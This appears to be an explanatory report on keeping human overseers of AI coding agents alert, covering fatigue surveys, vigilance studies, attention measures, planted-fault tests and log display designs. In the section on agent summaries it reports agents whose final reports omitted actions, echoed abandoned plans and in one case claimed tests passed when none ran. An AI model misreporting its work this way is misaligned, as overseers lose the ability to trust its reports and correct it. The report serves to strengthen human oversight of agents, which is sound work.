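Anthropic separately reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool. An engineer who spent all 20 hours reading would get through about 5% of the output. Much of the output probably doesn't need reading, but someone has to decide which parts do.

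Agents' requests give little indication of how urgent they are. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger. The person supervising them has to look into each request to judge its urgency, and by then has already made the effort of switching tasks.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as writing standing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions in six months, but this does not mean that people spend 22% of their hours managing agents. Park explains that an automated classifier identified meta-work from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, which leaves room for error. Outsiders cannot check the results because Anthropic released no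 raw data.

The time a person spends working with agents is hard to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts each window in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who answers four agents in the same window is recorded as spending 10 minutes, not 40. But windows spent only reading are not counted, so the method misses the part of oversight that takes the most care.

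These figures show that people have far more agent output than they can read and are doing more work to manage it. That would tire many people but might suit others, and none of the figures measures fatigue.

### The "brain fry" survey

The best-known figures on fatigue come from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. The main question was whether people had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. That is at most about 210 people, some of whom may have felt it only once.

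In *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others.

Rogelberg writes that self-reported productivity "plummeted" among people who used four or more AI tools. The drop looks milder in Isarta's *Brain Fry*, where average self-rated productivity was 3.3 with one tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. People with the most tools still rated themselves above those with one. The number of tools is also a poor guide to the number of agents, because a person can run ten agents in a single tool.

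The survey cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, because it was cross-sectional and the researchers questioned each person only once and compared different people. In a hypothetical example, 40% of people in demanding jobs and 10% of people in easy jobs are exhausted, regardless of how much AI they oversee. If demanding jobs make up 70% of the high-oversight group and 30% of the low-oversight group, then 31% of the high-oversight group will be exhausted, compared with 19% of the low-oversight group. Oversight would appear to raise exhaustion by more than half even though it had no effect.

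The causation could also run the other way, since a tired person may hand more work to AI or find the same amount of checking more burdensome. Because each person rated both their AI use and their fatigue, a bad week might also worsen both ratings. The brain-fry question is harder still to interpret, because people have to diagnose the cause of their own fatigue to answer it. BCG is suitably cautious in its short summary of the article, writing only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

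According to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, workers with brain fry also reported more mistakes, both minor and major, but nobody checked these reports independently. Overseers may be unable to count their own errors, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment were almost as confident after missing a fault as after fixing one.

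Workers who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks had burnout scores about 15% lower, according to the newsletter article *AI Brain Fry*. This fits the idea that AI is tiring when people must supervise it closely and restful when it takes over dull work. But this finding is open to the same objections as the negative ones, because people with supportive managers may have more freedom to hand over dull work and may also be less burnt out for other reasons. Axios reports that replacing routine tasks can reduce brain fry itself, whereas BCG claims in its summary that it can reduce emotional exhaustion, which is closer to burnout.

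A stronger study would follow the same people as their number of agents changed, or randomly assign teams to different amounts of oversight. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, partly did this by studying a 200-person US technology firm for eight months. Rogelberg reports that they found AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout and eventually made work less efficient. Employees processed more information and had a weaker boundary between work and the rest of life. Eight months is long enough to observe habits changing, but one firm's workload can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI.

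### Does the fatigue last?

Accounts of brain fry include both fatigue that passes after a short break and fatigue that lasts until the next morning, which matters more. In Isarta's article, a survey co-author says that it disappears with a break, which would distinguish it from burnout. But a finance director quoted by Axios could no longer tell whether their work made sense and had to leave it until the next day. The survey does not show how common each experience is, because it did not measure anyone's fatigue before and after a rest.

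Some occupational psychologists measure fatigue with a questionnaire on the "need for recovery", which asks, for example, whether people find it hard to relax at the end of a working day. Others ask people to rate their fatigue in a diary several times a day, so that researchers can compare each person's bad days with their good ones.

The diary study *"Did You Have a Nice Evening?"* (Sonnentag, Binnewies and Mojza, 2008) surveyed 166 public administration employees daily for one working week about their evenings, their sleep and how they felt. People who had not mentally switched off from work in the evening felt more fatigued the next morning. Because the evening came before the fatigue, this is better evidence about cause than a single survey, though a difficult problem at work could both occupy someone's evening and tire them the next day.

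Agents could make it harder to stop thinking about work in the evening. A programmer who leaves three of them running after work has a reason to keep checking a phone until bedtime, in case one has stopped for permission. A diary study could test this by having people leave agents running on randomly chosen evenings and comparing each person's fatigue on the mornings after those evenings and after others. It could also include short morning tests containing planted faults, to find out whether people who still feel tired miss more of them.

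## Detecting lapses and restoring attention

An overseer who feels tired may still catch every fault, and one who feels fine may be missing them. A manager who wants to step in before a dangerous command gets through needs a measure of attention that works during the shift. The main candidates record quite different things:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How demanding the work feels, or how sleepy the person is | Lapses that the person did not notice or does not want to admit |
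| Reaction-time test | Speed of response to a simple signal over a few minutes | Lapses at any other time, and poor judgement |
| Eye and pupil measures | Gaze, blinks, eyelid closure and pupil size | A person looking at a fault without recognising it |
| EEG | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Whether an alert person is thinking about the task |
| Heart measures | Heart rate and the variation between beats | Whether a change comes from inattention, posture or stress |
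| Behaviour logs | Time on each item, typing and mouse movement | Whether a person who has stopped typing is reading |
| Seeded tests | Whether the person catches a planted fault | Faults unlike the planted ones |

### Asking people and timing their reactions

On the best-known workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance and effort, and their frustration. These ratings measure how hard the work feels, which poorly predicts lapses in a job where little happens. The students who supervised simulated drones rated their workload as fairly low while their engagement fell sharply.

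Sleepiness ratings seem more useful. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 17 working controllers before, during and after their shifts. Each time, the controllers also took a three-minute test in which a signal appeared every three seconds and they pressed a button in response. The researchers analysed 471 of these tests.

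By the end of a shift, the controllers felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses, meaning responses that took longer than half a second. They still rarely missed a signal. Their sleepiness ratings were clearly higher on evening and night shifts than on day shifts, but average reaction times and lapses did not differ significantly. Asking controllers how sleepy they felt therefore revealed a difference that the test did not, though people may be less candid when an honest answer could mean losing a shift.

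Even before work, the controllers reacted more slowly than a comparison group of 36 people who had been awake for 20 hours. Drogoul and colleagues suggest that the controllers were chronically tired. However, the controllers averaged 42 years old and the comparison group 23, and reactions slow with age, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to fatigue.

The most widely used reaction test, the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), presents a signal at unpredictable moments. In *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) gave a three-minute version to 38 controllers before and after a live shift, and to 13 trainees before and after simulator sessions. The controllers' average reaction time rose from 379 to 401 milliseconds, while the trainees' fell from 531 to 501, but neither change was significant.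 Only 33% to 55% of individuals changed in the expected direction, which is no better than chance.

A single short test is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular person is fit to continue. Short tests are better suited to comparing groups, or comparing one person's results across many tests. They also take the overseer away from the work, so they cannot cover the periods when a lapse would matter.

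### Sensors on the body

A watch can record continuously without interrupting anyone. Aich and colleagues took two-minute readings from a sports watch and combined heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing rate, blood oxygen and the watch's own stress score into one index. The index changed in the expected direction for 68% to 80% of people. The average change was statistically significant among the trainees, but not among the controllers on live shifts (p = 0.084). Without the stress score, which nearly duplicates heart rate, the evidence of a change among the controllers was weaker still (p = 0.18).

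The meaning of the index is also unclear. Higher arousal is scored as higher risk, yet scores fell over the working period in both groups. A supervisor who treated a high score as a warning would conclude that controllers are safest at the end of a shift. The researchers expected the fall, since monotonous work lowers arousal, but they acknowledge that posture, time of day or getting used to the device could also explain it. In the live shifts, the index was unrelated to reaction time.

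David Prendez's dissertation, *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviews 23 recent studies of wearable sensors and eye trackers, with 9 to 60 participants each. The most consistent signs of low vigilance were longer or more frequent blinks and more time with the eyes closed. Other measures gave contradictory results. Findings from five studies were split three to two on whether pupils grow or shrink as vigilance falls, and two studies found opposite changes in the same measures of heart-rate variability. The review included only studies with significant results, so the full evidence is probably more mixed. Eye closure is mainly a sign of sleepiness, so it may not reveal when someone is daydreaming with their eyes open.

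EEG can track moment-to-moment changes in alertness, partly through slow rhythms called alpha and theta waves. But the equipment is awkward to wear and movement degrades the signal, so Prendez left it out of the review. Drogoul and colleagues also consider EEG and eye tracking impractical for field use, despite their greater sensitivity.

Even a good measure of alertness may not show whether someone is checking the right thing. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants wore a watch and smart glasses. None of the watch's cardiac and respiratory measures reliably distinguished tasks in which people resolved a hidden fault from tasks in which they did not. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

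Across all participants, people's eyes paused about 147 times a minute in tasks where they resolved the fault, compared with 167 when they missed it. But the 16 people who resolved one fault and missed another made about seven more pauses a minute when they succeeded. A system that compared each overseer's gaze with the average could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about most of them.

The same 16 people rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught the fault. Ten rated themselves higher on that task and one rated themselves lower. A manager could therefore ask, "Did you check this less carefully than usual?"

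### What the work log reveals

The clearest difference between caught and missed faults was how much time people spent not typing. Participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they resolved a hidden fault and 43% when they missed it, a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Typing rate and mouse distance did not distinguish the two outcomes, so an employer who measured diligence by typing rate would be measuring something unrelated to success.

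But a pause in typing does not prove careful reading. Some participants may have stopped because they had already noticed something odd, and an overseer who has left the desk also stops typing. A log is better evidence that an item went unread than that someone read it carefully. Even at 800 words a minute, the fastest confirmed reading speed, a 500-word change takes more than 37 seconds to read. If an overseer approves it after ten seconds, the log shows without any sensor that most of it went unread.

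### Privacy and the risk of punishing tired people

Continuous monitoring of heart rate or eye movements can reveal illness, stress and poor sleep as well as inattention. Aich and colleagues say that any such system needs an evaluation of consent, data control, and the risk that employers use it to punish staff instead of supporting them. They also suggest that investigators could consult the system's scores after an accident. That would give staff a reason to distrust the system, because readings meant to help them could be used as evidence against them.

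Detection errors make it harder to justify punishing people for lapses. If 10% of overseers are impaired at any time, and a sensor correctly classifies 80% of both impaired and alert people, 1,000 checks will flag 80 impaired people and 180 alert ones, so more than two thirds of the flags will be wrong. A wrong flag does little harm if it leads to a ten-minute paid break. But if flags lead to lost pay or a note on someone's record, most of the people penalized will have been alert, and everyone else will learn to hide their tiredness.

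A safer arrangement would show the readings only to the wearer, who could ask for relief without giving a reason. The employer would still need to know whether dangerous commands are getting through, but it can measure that for a whole team with seeded tests.

### Breaks, interruptions and rotation

A half-hour break helped in Mackworth's Clock Test, and Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call or feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline in detection. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a sign telling overseers to stay alert is unlikely to help.

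Short interruptions also worked in other early experiments. In one, people pressed buttons in response to lights while watching a clock-like display for double steps. Those who watched without a pause missed more double steps and responded to the lights more slowly as time went on. Both declines were much smaller in those who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. In another experiment, people who were interrupted after 40 minutes responded faster afterwards, and they improved more after a longer interruption.

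There is less evidence for an exact rest length or rotation. Prendez's review of 52 studies on remedies includes two on breaks. One tested different kinds of break, including 45-second videos, with 101 people. The other gave 160 people watching Mackworth's clock either a rest or a demanding visual task partway through. The review lists both the rest and the change of task as strategies that can improve vigilance, but does not report how much either helped.

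According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how their performance changes over that period. Many airports would prefer longer sessions. The limit is reasonable given how early performance declines in laboratory studies, but it is not a measured threshold.

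### Telling people how they are doing

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, by Matthew Robison and colleagues, reports the largest recent test of feedback. Students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and pressed a key whenever they saw a zero among normal and reversed letter Ds. After each block of 90 characters, they had a ten-second pause, during which half saw an accuracy score and the rest saw only that the block had ended.

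In the first experiment, 595 students did this for nine minutes. Sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and hardly changed with it, partly because students improved after seeing their first score. The second experiment, with 99 students, lasted 18 minutes. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

The students without feedback had a ten-second pause about every 90 seconds, and their performance still declined steeply. Very brief pauses therefore do not prevent a decline in a task this fast, even if 30-second pauses every five minutes helped in a slower one.

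A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. Robison and colleagues then found that this group had scored more than one standard deviation higher on reasoning tests than the first group. Across the two groups, feedback helped students with low scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. Differences in reasoning ability may explain why feedback did not help the third group, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the universities and laboratories also differed. If the explanation is right, feedback may do little for a team of highly skilled programmers.

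How feedback works is also uncertain. Students who received it did not report being more motivated than those who didn't. Robison and colleagues think it may help people notice when their performance is slipping. But they cite older experiments in which false feedback improved performance, which suggests that feedback does not always have to be accurate to help. In other work they cite, occasionally asking people to judge their own performance reduced the decline in performance about as much as real feedback did.

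Some benefits of feedback last after it stops. Soldiers who received feedback while training to detect improvised bombs later did better on a test without feedback than soldiers who had trained without it, but their performance still declined during the test.

### Caffeine, brain stimulation and the ranking of remedies

Prendez sorted the remedies in the 52 studies into 18 kinds and rated how practical each would be to keep using without outside support. The ratings depend on how long a remedy takes, how often people must repeat it, and whether it needs a helper or special equipment.

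| Practicality | Remedies |
|---|---|
| High | Breaks, caffeine, sugar-based drinks, chewing gum, meditation |
| Middle | Sleep, exercise, training, task changes, sensory stimulation, light colour, light intensity, drugs, monetary rewards, the presence of other people |
| Low | Electrical or magnetic brain stimulation, light directed at the head, feedback from brain or skin signals |

This ranking reflects only how convenient the remedies are, not how well they work. The review rates chewing gum highly based on one study with 13 participants. It also rates meditation highly, although the studies typically repeated it more than seven times, which should rule out a high rating under the review's own definition. The review excluded studies that found no significant effect, so it cannot show how often the remedies fail. The 18 remedies do not include performance feedback of the kind Robison tested.

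Three studies tested caffeine, with 24 to 60 participants, and two of them also involved other active substances. Seven studies tested electrical or magnetic brain stimulation, with 10 to 78 participants. The review gives no effect sizes for either, so it can't be used to estimate how many more signals an overseer would catch after drinking coffee. Coffee is cheap and familiar, but it may keep a night-shift worker awake the next morning. Brain stimulation needs trained staff and a device on the head, which is hard to justify for someone approving commands at a desk.

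### Planting known threats

Airports already run seeded tests on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat and then learns that the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes two purposes besides measuring performance, which are to make threats appear more often and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive.

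According to Rapiscan's *Threat Image Projection*, a manufacturer's description, the supervisor can set how often fictional threats appear, which kinds to use and how long the screener has to decide. A fictional threat that fits poorly with the other items in a bag is easier to spot, which inflates the screener's score. Projection also leaves artefacts in about one image in six, though these affect detection less than other factors do.

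Real bombs are so rare that it is difficult to establish whether the practice helps screeners find them. The best evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T was present in 10% of 250 displays. In another block, half of the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered throughout, all containing a T, and were shown where it was after they answered. The other students had a short run of 50 extra displays, half of them containing a T, in the middle of the block. Both methods improved detection in the original 250 displays, with few false alarms.

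This result is encouraging because other remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. According to Becker and colleagues, those remedies include making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the screen they have not yet looked at.

But people improved only at finding the kind of target that had been planted. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, people became better at finding real Ts (by about 0.8 standard deviations) but not real Os, and likewise when all were Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often. Detection rose from 68% to 76%, but people did not inspect more of the display before giving up.

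If an organisation plants only destructive commands as tests, its overseers may learn to look for deletions without getting better at spotting a leak of customer data. Test designers need to vary the faults and keep adding new kinds, including some from real incidents.

How often faults are planted also matters. In Becker's study, planted displays raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%, and a final experiment suggested that people searched better because targets seemed more common, not just because of the feedback. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous, planting ten more dangerous commands per thousand raises the share to only about 1%, the rate at which people in Wolfe's baggage-like search missed 30% of targets. A realistic number of planted faults might therefore measure oversight well without improving it much.

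Estimating one person's detection rate reliably takes many tests. An overseer who catches 80% of planted faults in the long run could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 20 of them. With 100, the likely range narrows to between 72% and 88%. For this reason, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data. It also recommends using a large library of threats representative of what screeners are supposed to find. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training, so a small sample could make a competent screener retrain unnecessarily.

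Planted faults also have to be harmless, like the command in Anthropic's test, which never ran. A fault planted in finished code is riskier, because someone has to remove it even when the reviewer approves the change.

### A two-hour watch

These findings suggest a schedule for two people who share oversight of a team's agents, assuming the agents ask for permission about once every two minutes.

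| When | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Both people rate their sleepiness, and the more alert one watches first | **Partly evidence:** ratings rose over controllers' shifts. Using them to choose who starts is a guess. |
| 0:00–0:30 | The first person watches while the second does other work | **Evidence:** laboratory performance usually declines within the first half-hour. |
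| Every 5 minutes | The watcher looks away for 30 seconds | **Evidence:** one early laboratory experiment on a different task. |
| Once per half-hour, at a random moment | A planted fault appears, and the watcher learns the result at once | **Partly evidence:** planted targets helped in the laboratory. This rate is a guess. |
| 0:30–1:00 | They swap | **Partly evidence:** a half-hour break restored performance on Mackworth's clock. Whether other work is as restful as a break is a guess. |
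| 1:00–2:00 | They repeat the first hour, and each says whether they are checking less carefully than usual | **Partly evidence:** such comparisons tracked success in the coding-agent experiment. Asking during a watch is a guess. |

Nobody has tested the whole schedule. The short pauses are safe only if agents wait for an answer. If agents continue unless someone stops them, the other person has to cover each 30-second pause, which interrupts their own work every five minutes. In that case, it may be better to drop the pauses and swap every 20 minutes.

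Each person alternates an hour of watching with an hour of other work, which should probably not be reviewing agents' code because that would add to the same kind of strain. With one planted fault every half-hour, there are two in each watch and eight in a day of four watches. Collecting 100 results for one person would take two and a half weeks, so until then a manager should use the scores to judge the arrangement rather than individuals.

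## Displays that pace, group and highlight changes

Besides scheduling breaks and planting faults, a team can redesign the overseer's screen so that fewer items compete for attention and the important ones stand out. Every such redesign hides or delays something, and some popular ones help less than people expect.

### Slower updates

A log that gains seven lines a second overloads its reader from the first minute. One remedy is a buffer, which holds new items and releases them together at intervals so the overseer can read a still screen in between. If items arrive at random, they wait half the interval on average and the full interval at worst, so a one-minute buffer delays them by an average of 30 seconds. That delay hardly matters for an item reporting a finished edit, but it is too long for one reporting a command that is already deleting files.

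Buffering also removes the movement that normally draws the eye to a change. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) gives some idea of the harm. In the experiment, 35 people watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and had to report significant changes, such as a sudden descent or a turn towards the ship. Five times in each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. When the picture returned, people saw only the new positions, much as they would on a screen that updates every 30 or 120 seconds.

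*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people with no aid missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened while the screen was blank, compared with 30% of those that happened in view. They had to rate their workload during the blank periods, so distraction may explain part of the difference. Still, a buffered display should probably mark what has changed since the last update.

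### Marking and logging changes

St. John's team compared several ways of doing this. One group had only the map. For another, a red triangle marked each aircraft that had changed. A third had a table called CHEX (Change History EXplicit), in which the computer logged the time of each significant change, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a row highlighted its aircraft on the map.

People with the table reported changes 57% faster than people with the map alone, and missed none. People with the triangles also missed few changes, but they made the most errors of any group about what had changed. They could see which aircraft to look at but often had to guess what was different. A coloured dot beside a file name would likewise show a programmer which file to look at, but not what had changed in it.

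The table did much worse in a busier job. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), 51 students classified aircraft by threat and shot down hostile ones while also watching for changes. Those with a version of the table missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, not a significant difference. The group with the table also reported a higher mental load (7.2 out of 10, against 6.3) and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship. They looked at the table only 2.4% of the time, but they looked straight at a change without noticing it more often than the other group did.

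The researchers then had 39 other students do nothing but detect changes. This time the table reduced misses by about 1.6 standard deviations and lowered mental load, so the competing work is the most likely reason for the earlier failure. Clutter may have contributed, because this version listed every change, while the original listed only significant ones. A change log therefore suits someone whose only job at that moment is to watch. A programmer who writes code while agents run is closer to the busy students, and might do better without another panel.

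Fading unimportant items makes the important ones stand out without adding a panel. St. John and Smallman describe a related study in which the computer used simple rules to rate each aircraft's threat and faded the less threatening ones. Performance improved substantially. A display could fade routine log lines in the same way. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, cite evidence that detection declines more steeply over time when signals are faint, so making important lines stand out may help most late in a watch.

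With any kind of highlighting, people may stop looking at whatever the computer has not marked. St. John and colleagues could not measure this, because their computer marked every significant change. The flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues gives a rough indication of the effect. People responded to 59% of the events that their automated aid did not flag, compared with 97% without an aid.

Suppose a display marks a share m of all faults, and the overseer catches every marked fault and a share u of the unmarked ones. If the same person would catch a share b with no marking at all, highlighting increases the total caught when

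m + (1 − m)u > b

With Skitka's figures, the display would have to mark more than 93% of faults to be worth having. Suppose instead that unaided people catch only 52% of faults, as in the worst case after an interruption, and that marking reduces their detection of unmarked faults in the same proportion, to 32%. Then the display needs to mark only about 30% of faults. Highlighting is therefore most useful where people are poor at spotting changes. This calculation gives all faults equal weight, but the unmarked ones may be new kinds of fault or the work of an attacker who knows the marking rules.

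### Replay after an absence

St. John and colleagues also tested replay as a way to catch up. Another group could press a button to replay everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. The replay group took an average of 32 seconds to report a change that had happened while the screen was blank, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 10 for people with the table. They also reported only half of these changes.

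They still used the button more than 30 times per scenario and did not use it less as the experiment went on. Watching events unfold apparently feels informative even when it isn't, so people who ask for a replay feature may be poor judges of whether it would help them.

Replay would probably be worse for an agent's log. An hour of log with 300 events would play in three minutes at that speed, so the viewer would have to take in 100 events a minute. Replay might still help someone investigate a fault they already know about, because it preserves the order of events, but the experiment did not test this.

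### Grouping related items

When one fault sets off 30 alarms, a display that groups them under a single heading can spare the operator 29 decisions. In plants, this is often part of alarm rationalisation, in which engineers review each alarm, remove those that need no response and combine those that share a cause. This should reduce both overload and alarm fatigue. Low alarm rates are achievable, since a third of operator consoles met the recommended rate, but comparing consoles does not show whether grouping helps operators find faults.

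The danger is that a group can absorb an unrelated fault. Suppose a display combines all alarms that arrive within two minutes of the first, and unrelated alarms arrive at random about once every ten minutes. The chance that at least one of them falls into the group is

1 − e^(−2/10) = 18%

An operator who deals with the main fault and clears the group would then dismiss a second fault without seeing it in about one of every five or six groups. Grouping by the equipment involved should cause fewer of these mistakes than grouping by time alone.

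The headings used to group an agent's work also matter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct, using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps with boxes around repeated actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each with its evidence.

People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list of requirements. The list also took the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with seven for the flowchart. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the order makes sense, since many people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

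### Batching notifications

Batching delivers notifications at set times so that they interrupt people less often. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested it for two weeks with 237 smartphone users in India. An app delivered their notifications never, every hour, three times a day or as usual.

People who received notifications in three batches a day reported less inattention than those with normal delivery, by 0.65 standard deviations, and unlocked their phones about a third less often. They also worried more about missing important notifications, by 0.68 standard deviations. Hourly batches made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. People who received no notifications were more anxious than those with normal delivery and no more attentive.

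These results are only somewhat encouraging for overseers. The study measured how attentive people felt, not whether they noticed more. The schedule that worked delivered batches at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, so a notification could wait up to six hours during the day and twelve overnight. That delay may be acceptable for finished code, but not for a security alert. Participants could also open any app to check for urgent messages, and an overseer would need a similar way to check between batches.

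Batching also leaves agents idle when they stop for permission. An agent that works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention is busy at most 80% of the time. If requests are released every 15 minutes and the agent stops at a random point in the cycle, it waits an extra 7.5 minutes on average, which lowers that maximum to about 53%.

Mitchell and colleagues propose batching by task instead of by time, so that the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes for review together. This could reveal faults that are hard to see in single prompts. For instance, a reviewer who saw an agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor would be more likely to notice the problem. The reviewer would still need to approve sending the file beforehand, because it cannot be recalled afterwards.

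### Summaries and the record behind them

A summary saves more reading than any other design, but one written by the agent leaves out most of the agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their actions in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

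Any short summary has to leave out most actions. The more serious problem is that the reports gave little sign of trouble. Their omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. When an agent departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the log. A report may therefore be least reliable when the agent has done something unexpected.

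Some agent claims had no supporting action in the log. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays mark claims about results when the log contains no action that verified them. The overseer could then spend time on the unsupported claims.

Links from a summary to the record help people find information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that divides an agent's record into an activity feed, a timeline, files and terminal commands. Eight people used both this display and a standard one to answer questions about what agents had done, such as how long a step took. With the divided display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%.

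In this test, people knew what to look for, and the questions came with guidance on where to look. An overseer usually has to notice a problem without a question to prompt them. The linked checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested helped people find errors faster but barely improved accuracy. One weakness may have been that its ticks relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Ticks based on the log would be safer, but they would still cover only what a program can check.

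### Prompts that force deliberation

Most of these designs make review easier, but forced-deliberation prompts deliberately make it harder in order to counter approval fatigue and automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring overseers to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", or explicitly verify something before the agent takes a consequential step. They did not test these ideas in the paper.

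In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions with an AI's advice. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose designs by user satisfaction would probably reject the effective ones. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

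Delay alone does not seem to help. Making people wait before answering has mostly failed to improve their detection of rare targets in visual search. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people shown a direct statement of the combined effect of an agent's earlier steps did at least as well as people who had to read a log of those steps, and they took less time.

A general instruction to check may achieve little. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, most participants who missed a hidden fault had done some extra checking, but often of the wrong thing. Most of them could truthfully have answered yes to "Have you checked this?" A specific question such as "What happens if a customer refunds the full amount?" might have exposed the billing fault, but someone would have had to think of it first.

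Permission prompts already add friction, yet most of Anthropic's testers still approved the dangerous command. Any new question could also become routine after a few hundred repetitions, and the experiments on deliberation were too short to rule this out. For someone who sees 240 prompts a day, answering a 20-second question at each one would take 80 minutes. Friction is worth adding if it is rare and makes people look at specific evidence they would otherwise skip. An extra confirmation button on every command mostly adds work.

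### Redesigning a screen with 300 events an hour

Suppose a programmer oversees four agents whose shared log shows 300 events an hour, or one every 12 seconds. At ten words each, the events take about 13 minutes to read at an average speed, without any checking. The new screen shows 12 grouped changes instead:

| Events in the old log | Rows on the new screen | Information given up |
|---|---|---|
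| 180 file reads and searches | None | Which files the agents opened, including any they had no reason to open |
| 66 edits and 44 test or build runs | 6, one for each requirement | The order of the edits, abandoned attempts, and test failures that the agents later fixed |
| 9 installations and network requests | 3, one for each outside address | The timing and number of requests |
| 1 forced push, which overwrites the shared history of the code | 1 | Nothing |
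| No events | 2, for planned steps that never happened | Nothing, because the old log did not show missing steps |

The numbers are invented, but one irreversible command an hour is realistic. In the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for such commands. Agents also abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, so missing steps get their own rows.

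The row for a billing change might read: "Agent's description: refunds now reduce the invoice total. Three files changed. 18 tests passed after the last edit. No test file mentions refunds." A program fills in everything after the first sentence using the files and the log, so the agent cannot report a test run that never happened. Selecting the row shows the roughly 18 events it summarizes.

The forced push appears immediately, and the agent waits for the programmer to answer a specific question, such as whose work the push would overwrite. The other rows appear when a piece of work is finished, or after 15 minutes at the latest. The programmer therefore gets fewer interruptions, but may learn up to 15 minutes late that an agent has misunderstood its task. Network requests that send data out would still need approval first.

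The programmer still has to check the changes inside each group. If 12 rows arrive an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the programmer needs 24 minutes an hour. If each row takes four minutes because it covers many edits, the total is 48 minutes, and the simplest queue model gives an average wait of 16 minutes before a review begins. A team that looked only at the number of rows could easily assign this programmer too many agents.

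The new screen could also put events that are dangerous only in combination into separate rows. For example, the step that copies invoice rows into report.csv would appear in a code row, and the request to send that file would appear in a network row. Each network row could list the files sent and the sources of their contents to reduce this risk, though a program that traces data this way will miss some of the paths it takes.

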